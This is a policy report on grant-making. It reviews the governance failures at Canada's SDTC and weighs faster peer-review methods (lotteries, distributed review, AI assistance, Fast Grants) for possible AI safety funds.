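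SDTC launched the Seed grants in 2019 to give young companies $50,000 to $100,000 quickly. An accelerator, an organisation that advises and supports such companies, had to nominate each applicant, and the applicant then gave a five-minute pitch to a jury. The board approved the grants together in a "consent agenda", a list of routine items that passes with a single vote. The auditor general found that the board's Project Review Committee never had enough information to make the project assessments that the contribution agreements required. The finding applied to all $19.5 million of Seed funding.

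Because the board voted on the whole list at once, directors also could not leave the room for just one project. Those with a conflict stayed, voted for the list and abstained on the project concerned. Verschuren, who sat on the boards of two accelerators that nominated companies, argued that abstaining had the same effect as leaving, since nobody discussed the projects. The ethics commissioner disagreed, because other directors may hesitate to object while a colleague with an interest is present.

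SDTC made $38.5 million in relief payments over two rounds, in March 2020 and March 2021. It called the 2020 meeting on three days' notice and did not ask directors to declare conflicts. Its lawyer advised by phone that nobody needed to leave the meeting, because SDTC would treat every company equally. Verschuren proposed the motion, and NRStor, an energy storage company in which she was the majority shareholder, received $106,176. A year later it received another $111,485. By then, SDTC was paying companies at different rates, but nobody asked the lawyer whether his advice still applied.

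Verschuren argued that the payments were general measures and that she had followed legal advice. The commissioner found that she had broken the Conflict of Interest Act by taking part in both votes, but did not find that she had tried to influence the other directors. The payments had not been her idea. In *Allegations against former SDTC Board member dismissed* (2024), the commissioner rejected a complaint about another director, Guy Ouimet, who had voted for the same payments.

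### What reached the ministry

The ministry reviewed SDTC's corporate plans and annual reports, evaluated the programme every five years and looked at a cash-flow forecast before each payment. Officials could not tell from any of this whether a particular project qualified. The ministry never audited SDTC's compliance with the agreements in the almost seven years the auditor general examined.

One of the ministry's assistant deputy ministers regularly attended SDTC's board meetings and received all the documents. But neither the ministry nor SDTC had written down his role, and the directors took his presence as a sign that the ministry agreed with their decisions. When another ministry employee questioned whether the first Ecosystem project complied with the agreement, the ministry took no further action. SDTC's managers heard about the concern but did not tell the board.

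SDTC also failed to give the ministry information it was required to report. From 2018 it had to report every conflict of interest without delay, but it did not report 91 that its staff had declared. It also did not notify the ministry when it determined that 12 companies could not show they had properly spent a total of $6.2 million. Officials began asking about such debts only in December 2023.

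The ministry accepted all the recommendations the auditors made to it. It replied that SDTC was responsible for choosing and monitoring recipients, but promised stronger audits and a "liaison officer" who would have no part in decisions.

### The freeze and its cost to applicants

The ministry received allegations of mismanagement in February 2023 and hired a consultancy to investigate. In October, after reading the consultancy's report, the government suspended funding for new projects, according to Truck News' *Federal government suspends greentech foundation’s funding after investigation*. Verschuren resigned in November.

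The government lifted the freeze on 4 June 2024, the day the audit came out. The minister said in *Minister Champagne announces a new governance framework for cleantech funding* (Government of Canada, 2024) that SDTC's arm's-length model might once have seemed suitable but that a new model would strengthen oversight. The National Research Council would take over SDTC's work. The cabinet appointed three retired senior officials to SDTC's board the same day, according to testimony published by the House of Commons (2024). The auditor general, Karen Hogan, told MPs that no organisation had ever been abolished on the day she reported on it, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

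The freeze had lasted about eight months, although the government had expected to finish its corrections by the end of 2023. Investors and industry groups had warned that companies close to signing agreements could run out of cash. Members of the Canada Cleantech Alliance, an industry group, reported that $400 million of investment was on hold, according to Climate Tech Canada's *SDTC funding resumes, but with more oversight*.

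The companies had reason to give a high figure, but the complaint is plausible. If the auditors' estimate is right, about nine in ten of SDTC's larger awards were eligible, so the freeze probably held up many sound projects. The government cannot say how much harm the freeze did. Gunn Reid reports in *Ottawa can't say how many clean-tech firms went bankrupt* that the ministry, when asked which applicants had gone bankrupt while they waited, replied in December 2026 that it "does not hold records".

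### The inquiries up to 2026

Politicians often quoted larger sums than the audit supports. According to openparliament.ca, one MP spoke of $319 million in cases of conflict and claimed that all of it had gone to "appointees' interests", which the auditors had not concluded. A House of Commons committee asked the government to recover several sums, including $259 million for 96 projects in which directors had conflicts. The number of projects matches the 96 times that directors had correctly withdrawn, so the committee was probably asking for money back from companies whose awards had followed the conflict rules. Some awards are also counted in more than one of the sums.

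Much of the later news comes from Juno News and Rebel News, two partisan outlets hostile to the government, but they quote the government's written answers to MPs. After the audit, SDTC reviewed its projects again with help from three outside firms or experts. It found that five projects, which had received $34 million, were ineligible, according to Juno News' *Liberals won’t retrieve $34M paid to ineligible ‘green slush fund’ projects*. The government has not named the five or explained why the auditors found ten. It decided not to pursue the money because the companies had acted in good faith and an attempt to recover it was unlikely to succeed. In October 2026 the committee voted 5–4 against a motion to recover the money, according to Juno News' *Liberals vote down bid to recover $34M in ‘green slush fund’*.

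The federal police found insufficient evidence of a crime. They had collected SDTC's records after the House of Commons ordered the government to produce them, but returned them unread in July 2026, citing possible conflicts with constitutional rights. According to Gunn Reid's *RCMP never reviewed ‘green slush fund’ documents Parliament ordered*, they relied instead on the two official reports and public allegations. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about whatever else the records contain.

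SDTC's staff moved to the National Research Council in February 2025, and the foundation later dissolved. According to Rebel News' *SDTC paid $1 million for 'crisis management' lawyers*, no other body took over its duties in open freedom of information investigations. A government that delegates a fund could avoid this gap by naming a successor in the original agreement.

### What the missing controls would have cost

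Nobody appears to have measured how long controls like these take. The table gives rough estimates of the time each would add to a grant cycle if staff did the work alongside their other checks.

| Failure | Control that would probably have caught it | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible projects | A second employee checks each finalist against the contract's criteria, in writing | 0 to 2 |
| Directors voting despite conflicts | Staff compare the applicants with all earlier declarations, and the board votes separately where there is a match | 0 to 1 |
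| Seed grants without proper assessment | The committee receives a one-page assessment of each project before the vote | 0 to 2 |
| Relief payments without individual assessment | Staff check each company's need | 2 |
| New streams that might break the agreement | The ministry approves each stream in writing before it opens | 0, after a one-time delay |
| No compliance audit by the ministry | Officials audit a random sample of awards every year | 0 |
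| Unreported conflicts and debts | SDTC sends a report every quarter, even if there is nothing to declare | 0 |

The eligibility check would have taken little staff time because few proposals reached the Project Review Committee. SDTC's staff sent it 248 in almost seven years, or about three a month. Four hours on each would have added 2% to the 200 hours that staff already spent per proposal.

SDTC had time to check even the emergency payments. It planned to send the first money on 31 March 2020, eight days after the vote. Spending half an hour on each of the 118 companies would have taken 59 hours, or about two days for four people. The board could then have approved most of the companies together and voted separately on those with a conflict. Separate votes on all 63 cases over the two rounds, at two minutes each, would have taken about two hours.

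An annual audit would not have delayed any grants, because it would have covered awards SDTC had already made. If one award in ten is ineligible, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one ineligible award (1 − 0.9^10). Two annual samples raise the chance to 88%. The ministry could therefore have expected to find the problem by about 2019, four years before the allegations reached it. But the ministry would also have needed an official required to act on the results, since it had already ignored a warning from its own employee.

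The ministry could also have planned ahead to make a funding freeze less damaging. By law, only SDTC's full board could approve funding, but the agreement could have let outside reviewers block doubtful awards while an investigation continued. At three proposals a month, they would have received about 24 in eight months. Two reviewers could have divided these between them and, at a week per proposal, finished in 12 working weeks. Companies with sound projects would not have had to wait for the investigation to end.

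## Faster peer review: what trials and emergency funds have shown

The controls that SDTC lacked would have added a few days to each grant cycle, whereas peer review usually takes months. In 2025–26 UKRI took a median of 195 days to process applications on topics the researchers chose, and 127 days for calls on set topics, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). UKRI aims to cut these times to 90 and 60 days by 2031.

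Reading the proposals takes only part of that time. A funder also has to find reviewers, wait for them and arrange a panel meeting. Journals now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each reviewer who accepts, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), and funders rely on many of the same people. A funder can shorten the waiting without weakening the review. It can also review less, but how much it loses by doing so depends on how informative the reviews are.

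### How far reviewers agree

Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess the same set of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. They found no agreement among different reviewers' scores for the same application.

Most studies find some agreement between reviewers, though not much. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which normally runs from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly treat 0.75 as good. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites single-reviewer values of 0.17 to 0.37 at NSF and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. The Austrian figure means that differences between applications explain about 26% of the variation in scores, and the rest comes from the reviewers and chance.

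Averaging scores from more reviewers makes them more reliable. If one reviewer's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' scores has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.26, the average has a reliability of 0.51 with three reviewers and 0.76 with nine. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) reports a similar pattern in real reviews, where reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The unit is a small government team that runs experiments on how UKRI funds research.

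Choosing different reviewers seems to help less. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that only about 3% of the disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently harsher or more lenient than others. Hand-picked subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Clearer criteria might help, but the researchers expect small gains.

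Reviewers also agree less often on stronger applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the strongest.

Scores are similarly uneven at predicting later results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a study of 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation below the average for funded projects was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that nearly all of this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Between 2% and 20%, where most funding cut-offs fall, the scores did little better than chance. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and nobody can observe what the rejected projects would have produced. But *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research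 Funds* (2024), which summarises many such studies, also finds little or no relationship between scores and later results.

Reviewers can therefore recognise weak proposals, and perhaps a few outstanding ones, but they rank the rest poorly. A quick sift that removes only the weakest proposals probably rejects few good ones. A sift that keeps only the best quarter, like the one for the Systemic AI Safety Grants, depends on many of the distinctions on which reviewers disagree most.

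### Drawing lots among good proposals

Partial randomisation leaves those distinctions to chance. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has used it since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Assessors decide only whether an application is good enough, and all that pass enter a draw. The Academy wanted to reduce assessors' work in a heavily oversubscribed scheme and leave less room for unconscious bias.

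Other funders use lotteries more sparingly. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*. *To fund or not to fund?* describes how the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tried combining a jury's judgement with a draw. The jury read anonymised applications, rejected the weak ones and picked its favourites for funding. The remaining good proposals then entered a draw, which the foundation's legal officer supervised. A proposal that the jury recognised as outstanding therefore could not lose out by chance, as it can in the British Academy's draw.

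Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that after four rounds of the British Academy's lottery trial, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants were more accepting of the result. The mix of winners is more likely to have changed because different people applied than because of the draw itself. According to Campus Morning Mail, an analysis of earlier rounds by Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, the academics now evaluating the trial, found that random allocation would have made no difference by gender, ethnicity, institution or region.

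Partial randomisation has not made the British Academy's grant-making fast. The 2025–26 round closed on 5 November, and the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) gave 15 April, 161 days later, as the latest date for results. A draw takes minutes, but it replaces only the final ranking, so assessors still have to read every application. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded that there is too little evidence to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool.

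Coe argues in *Metascience comes of age* that the cut-off for the draw is arbitrary. If a gap of 0.2 marks is too small to matter, it is hard to say why a gap of one mark should matter. A funder could answer this objection by measuring how much its reviewers disagree and treating two proposals as tied when a new set of reviewers would often reverse their order.

A draw would stop people with conflicts of interest from influencing a public AI safety fund's final selection, although they could still help a friend's proposal over the threshold. However, it would also stop the priority-setting body from balancing the portfolio. Chance might select ten projects on interpretability and none on control, unless the body holds a separate draw for each topic.

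### Letting applicants review one another

Distributed peer review began in astronomy as a way to allocate telescope time. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) explains that ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, was receiving more proposals than its panels could comfortably handle. ALMA moved most of them to distributed review in 2021.

Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, studied more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews from before and after the change. The two methods produced similar patterns in how proposals ranked by subject, technical features and the applicants' characteristics. Applicants as a group therefore seem no more biased than panels, but the two methods could still choose different proposals.

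The Volkswagen Foundation tested that in 2024 by putting all 140 proposals for one interdisciplinary programme through both methods. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures.

| | Panel | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 70, after staff removed about half | All 140 |
| Reviewers | 8 | 323 |
| Reviews per proposal | 2, then discussion of 42 proposals | About 10 |
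| Average time per review | 39 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Total time | 279 hours | 1,763 hours |
| Length of the process | 13 to 14 weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Proposals chosen | 11 | 10 |

Only three proposals won under both methods. Random selections of 10 and 11 proposals from 140 would share about 0.8 on average, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict, but they still gave most of the money to different people.

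Much of the difference probably comes from luck in which reviewers each proposal gets. Butters and colleagues simulated the applicants' decision 500 times by resampling the reviews, and on average only 5.5 of the ten winners won again. About three-quarters of the proposals won at least once, and none won every time. More reviews per proposal made the result more stable, but only gradually. The panel may have been just as unstable. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford, one of the trial's evaluators, mentions Dutch research in which two panels given the same proposals agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. He suspects that reviewers disagree because they apply different standards.

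The trial does not show which method chose better research. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025) warn in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* against treating the panel's choice as the correct one. The foundation had committed to funding both sets, 18 projects in all, so someone could compare their results in a few years, though the sample is small.

The applicants finished in less than half the time because they all reviewed at once, whereas the panel worked in stages. But a panel does not need 13 weeks. AISI planned to decide the Systemic AI Safety Grants in about seven weeks, with outside reviewers whom UKRI had recruited before the deadline. Better scheduling of the panel could therefore probably have achieved some of the time saving in the Volkswagen trial.

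UKRI tried the method on fellowships for studying how AI is changing science. Each applicant reviewed eight to ten proposals, according to UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science*. The UK Metascience Unit found that the process was about three months shorter than typical UKRI calls, or 53–65% faster. Those figures imply a decision in roughly 50 to 80 days, compared with 140 to 170 for typical calls. This is weaker evidence than the Volkswagen trial because the comparison is with other calls, which may have differed in size or complexity.

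Both funders have continued to use distributed peer review. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which evaluated the Volkswagen trial, reports in *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* that submissions rose by 18% between the programme's first and second rounds of distributed review, so the extra work does not seem to have put applicants off. UKRI plans to use the method for more of its high-volume calls from October 2026. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) also applies it to requests for computing time on the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers. Applicants there review up to five proposals in three to four weeks.

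### What the method would mean for a large call

A call that attracts 800 applications, about as many as the Alignment Project received, needs 2,400 reviews if each application gets three. The table is based on an assumed one hour per review, the median in the Volkswagen trial.

| | Total reviews | Each of 150 outside reviewers | Each of 800 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviews per application | 2,400 | 16 reviews, about two days | 3 reviews, most of a morning |
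| Nine reviews per application | 7,200 | 48 reviews, more than a week | 9 reviews, just over a day |

If funders find it as hard to recruit reviewers as journals do, they would need to send 675 invitations to find the 150 outside reviewers. Good reliability requires roughly nine reviews per application, which would be close to impossible to get unless applicants served as reviewers.

At nine reviews each, the applicants would still spend 7,200 hours reviewing, or almost four years of one person's time. In a field as small as AI safety, most of those hours would otherwise go to AI safety research. If the fund could afford 60 projects, the other 740 applicants would receive only feedback in return for their work. Some would value that, since 88% of those surveyed in UKRI's trial said the process had improved their grant writing.

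A government would also lose some control over the agenda. Volkswagen Foundation staff said that in a panel meeting they could remind members what the call was for, and sometimes had to. Hundreds of applicants reviewing alone don't get that reminder. Butters and colleagues suggest that the funder keep a veto or add a second stage. Either would suit a split programme, in which the body that sets priorities could keep the final selection and explain in writing any departure from the applicants' ranking.

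### Gaming, secrecy and expertise in a small field

An applicant who reviews rivals has a reason to mark them down. The Volkswagen Foundation limited the effect by dropping the highest and lowest score for each proposal. Suppose a proposal has ten scores on a nine-point scale, and a dishonest reviewer gives it 1 instead of an honest 7. If all ten scores counted, its average would fall by 0.6. Under the foundation's rule, the 1 is dropped, but the next-lowest score, say a 5, now counts in place of the 7. The average of the remaining eight scores therefore falls by 0.25, which could still change the ranking of two close proposals.

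A few applicants in the trial gave scores well below everyone else's, and the rule removed most of those scores. Stafford saw no sign of strategic scoring. He argues that applicants who see only four or five of 140 proposals do not know which scores would help them without attracting attention.

UKRI has since added stronger safeguards. Its rules for a call on AI and sustainability, *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), split applications into two pools, and applicants review only those in the other pool. No two applicants review each other, and nobody reviews an application from their own institution. Moderators check the reviews, and UKRI may reject the application of anyone who gives low scores without justifying them. The two pools remove the incentive to cheat only if each has its own ranking and its own share of the money, because with one combined ranking, applicants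 could still gain by marking down the other pool.

These rules are easier to apply in a large call. Two pools of 400 leave plenty of suitable reviewers, but if 40 teams apply to work on one narrow problem, each pool has only 20, and the funder may have to exclude several as colleagues or recent co-authors. The Volkswagen Foundation decided against pools because its proposals were so varied that splitting them would have made it too hard to match reviewers to subjects. UKRI's software also cannot hide applicants' names, so reviewers in a small field will often score people they know.

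Distributed review also spreads unpublished ideas more widely, since eight or ten rivals read each proposal instead of two or three outsiders. Interviewees in the Volkswagen trial were not very worried about theft, because their projects were so specialised that everyone would notice it. Butters and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not hold for narrower calls. It seems especially doubtful in AI safety, where a competitor with enough computing power could try some ideas within weeks.

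A proposal might also describe a new way to attack AI models, and sending it to outside reviewers risks spreading the method. UKRI forbids reviewers to copy or share proposals and tells them to destroy their copies, but it has little way to check that they comply. A funder could ask applicants to put dangerous details in an annex that only its own staff read.

Applicants' most direct concern is reviewers' expertise. Coe reports that 66% of those surveyed in UKRI's trial strongly doubted that they would get appropriate reviewers. In the Volkswagen trial, about three-quarters expected suitable reviewers, but afterwards only 51% rated the expertise in their reviews as good. But applicants felt about as qualified to judge the proposals they received as panel members did. Reviewers from other disciplines gave only slightly higher scores, so they did not put unfamiliar work at a disadvantage.

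In very specialised subjects, Stafford points out, outside experts are usually the applicants' collaborators or rivals, so a mix of close and more distant reviewers for each proposal would probably work better than experts alone. Newcomers to AI safety with weak proposals would still have as much say as experienced researchers, which is a reason to remove the weakest applications, and the people who submitted them, before reviewing begins.

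### Short applications and staff decisions

Shorter applications save time for applicants and reviewers, and applicants in the Volkswagen trial said short proposals helped make the extra reviewing manageable. There is little direct evidence on whether shorter applications lead to worse choices. Reviewers struggle to rank proposals of middling quality even when they are long, so extra pages probably do little to help them choose among these. Extra pages matter more when a project depends on a difficult method whose faults only appear in the details.

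A funder can also leave some decisions to its staff, as NSF does with its RAPID and EAGER grants. The Volkswagen trial gives some support for having staff screen proposals. The foundation's programme directors removed about half the proposals before the panel saw them, and nine of the ten that the applicants chose had passed this screening, compared with about five if the cut had been random. Relying on the staff's screening would have lost the tenth, but that may be acceptable for halving the reviewers' work.

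UKRI is now testing whether its staff can reject weak applications themselves. Stafford (2026) describes a related experiment in which staff at several funders predict which proposals are least likely to succeed, while the normal review goes ahead unchanged. This will show whether staff agree with reviewers, though both could be wrong about the research. A new AI safety fund could safely run the same test in its first round.

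Lighter review methods make the most sense for small grants. *Community review* cites a Canadian programme in 2008 whose review may have cost more than giving every applicant a small grant. A fund offering £20,000 for three months' work should probably not ask several specialists to spend a day on each application.

### AI help with review

Funders have a growing reason to try AI because applicants already use it. According to Times Higher Education, funders worry that generative AI is raising both the number and the apparent quality of applications.

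Matching proposals to reviewers is the least controversial use of machine learning in peer review. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) describes DeepThought, a system that estimated how much each astronomer knew about a proposal's subject. Butters and colleagues report that participants in a 2018 trial at the European Southern Observatory liked the method, and that the reviews were no more subjective than usual.

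Several projects are testing whether language models can judge the proposals themselves. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* describes a study of how well models predict reviewers' scores. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes another study, due to finish by October 2026, which tests models at removing weak proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the human reviews, and scoring single criteria such as originality. UKRI also plans to compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions UKRI made.

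Past decisions are a convenient but poor standard for evaluating models. If a single reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.26, even a model that perfectly predicted the average score of a very large group would have a correlation of only about 0.51 (the square root of 0.26) with that reviewer's scores. A model that matched past decisions closely might just have learned the reviewers' habits, including their difficulty with proposals in the middle range. A more informative test would be to ask models to find specific errors in proposals, then have specialists check whether the errors are real.

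For now, UKRI lets reviewers use generative AI only to improve the wording of their reviews. They may not enter any part of an application into it or ask it to summarise or evaluate the content. AI safety funders have another reason for caution, because many proposals would examine products made by the same companies that make the leading models. Entering a plan to expose a model's weaknesses into that model could reveal the plan to the company. A funder could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, although that model might be less capable.

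### Fast Grants: decisions in 48 hours

The best-known attempt at very fast grant-making came from private donors during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Fortune (2023), Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen worried in March 2020 that the NIH was moving too slowly. They created Fast Grants with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, hosted the fund, which opened about ten days after they had the idea.

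The fund offered grants of $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers would decide and commit the money within 48 hours of receiving an application, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The reviewers therefore made the final selection themselves, without needing an official's approval. Recipients could spend the money as they liked but had to publish their results as preprints, drafts released before peer review.

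The organisers expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in a week (RealKM, 2021). They decided the first batch over the Easter weekend (Research Money, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). During 2020 the fund raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, an average of about $190,000 each. Even at 15 minutes per application, reading the first 4,000 would have taken 1,000 hours, or a week's full-time work for 25 people.

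The eligibility rules made fast review easier. Applicants had to be scientists at academic institutions who were already working on COVID-19, and the work had to be able to help within six months. Universities had already judged the applicants good enough to employ, so reviewers could rely on that judgment. The same rules in AI safety would exclude many independent researchers and newcomers.

A public funder could copy the fast decisions more easily than the fast payments. In the slower hypothetical cycle from the beginning, a two-day decision would cut time to money from 140 days to 65. Due diligence, the grant agreement and setting up payment would still take the other 63 days.

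When the founders later surveyed recipients, 32% said the grant had accelerated their work by "a few months" and 64% said the work would not have happened without it, according to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). Fast Grants also funded SalivaDirect, a saliva-based COVID-19 test whose developers at Yale had been unable to get timely money from their own School of Public Health.

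These answers suggest that the money arrived when scientists needed it. They are weaker evidence of how much difference the money made, because recipients had to guess what would have happened without it and had reason to be grateful to a funder who might pay them again. On his blog, Median Watch, Barnett describes a randomised trial in which winning funding had no clear effect on how many papers researchers published. Publication counts miss a lot, especially in an emergency, but the result shows why a funder should compare winners with similar people who did not win.

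The survey is even weaker evidence of whether the reviewers chose well. If Fast Grants had picked 260 eligible applicants at random, many would probably also have said their work depended on the grant. Good selection means the winners did more with the money than the rejected applicants would have, and the survey did not include the rejected applicants. Fast Grants could have tested this with almost no delay. Its reviewers could have marked a hundred borderline applications, funded half of them by lot, and checked a year later what both halves had achieved. Comparing the lottery winners with the reviewers' first choices would have shown whether those choices did better than chance.
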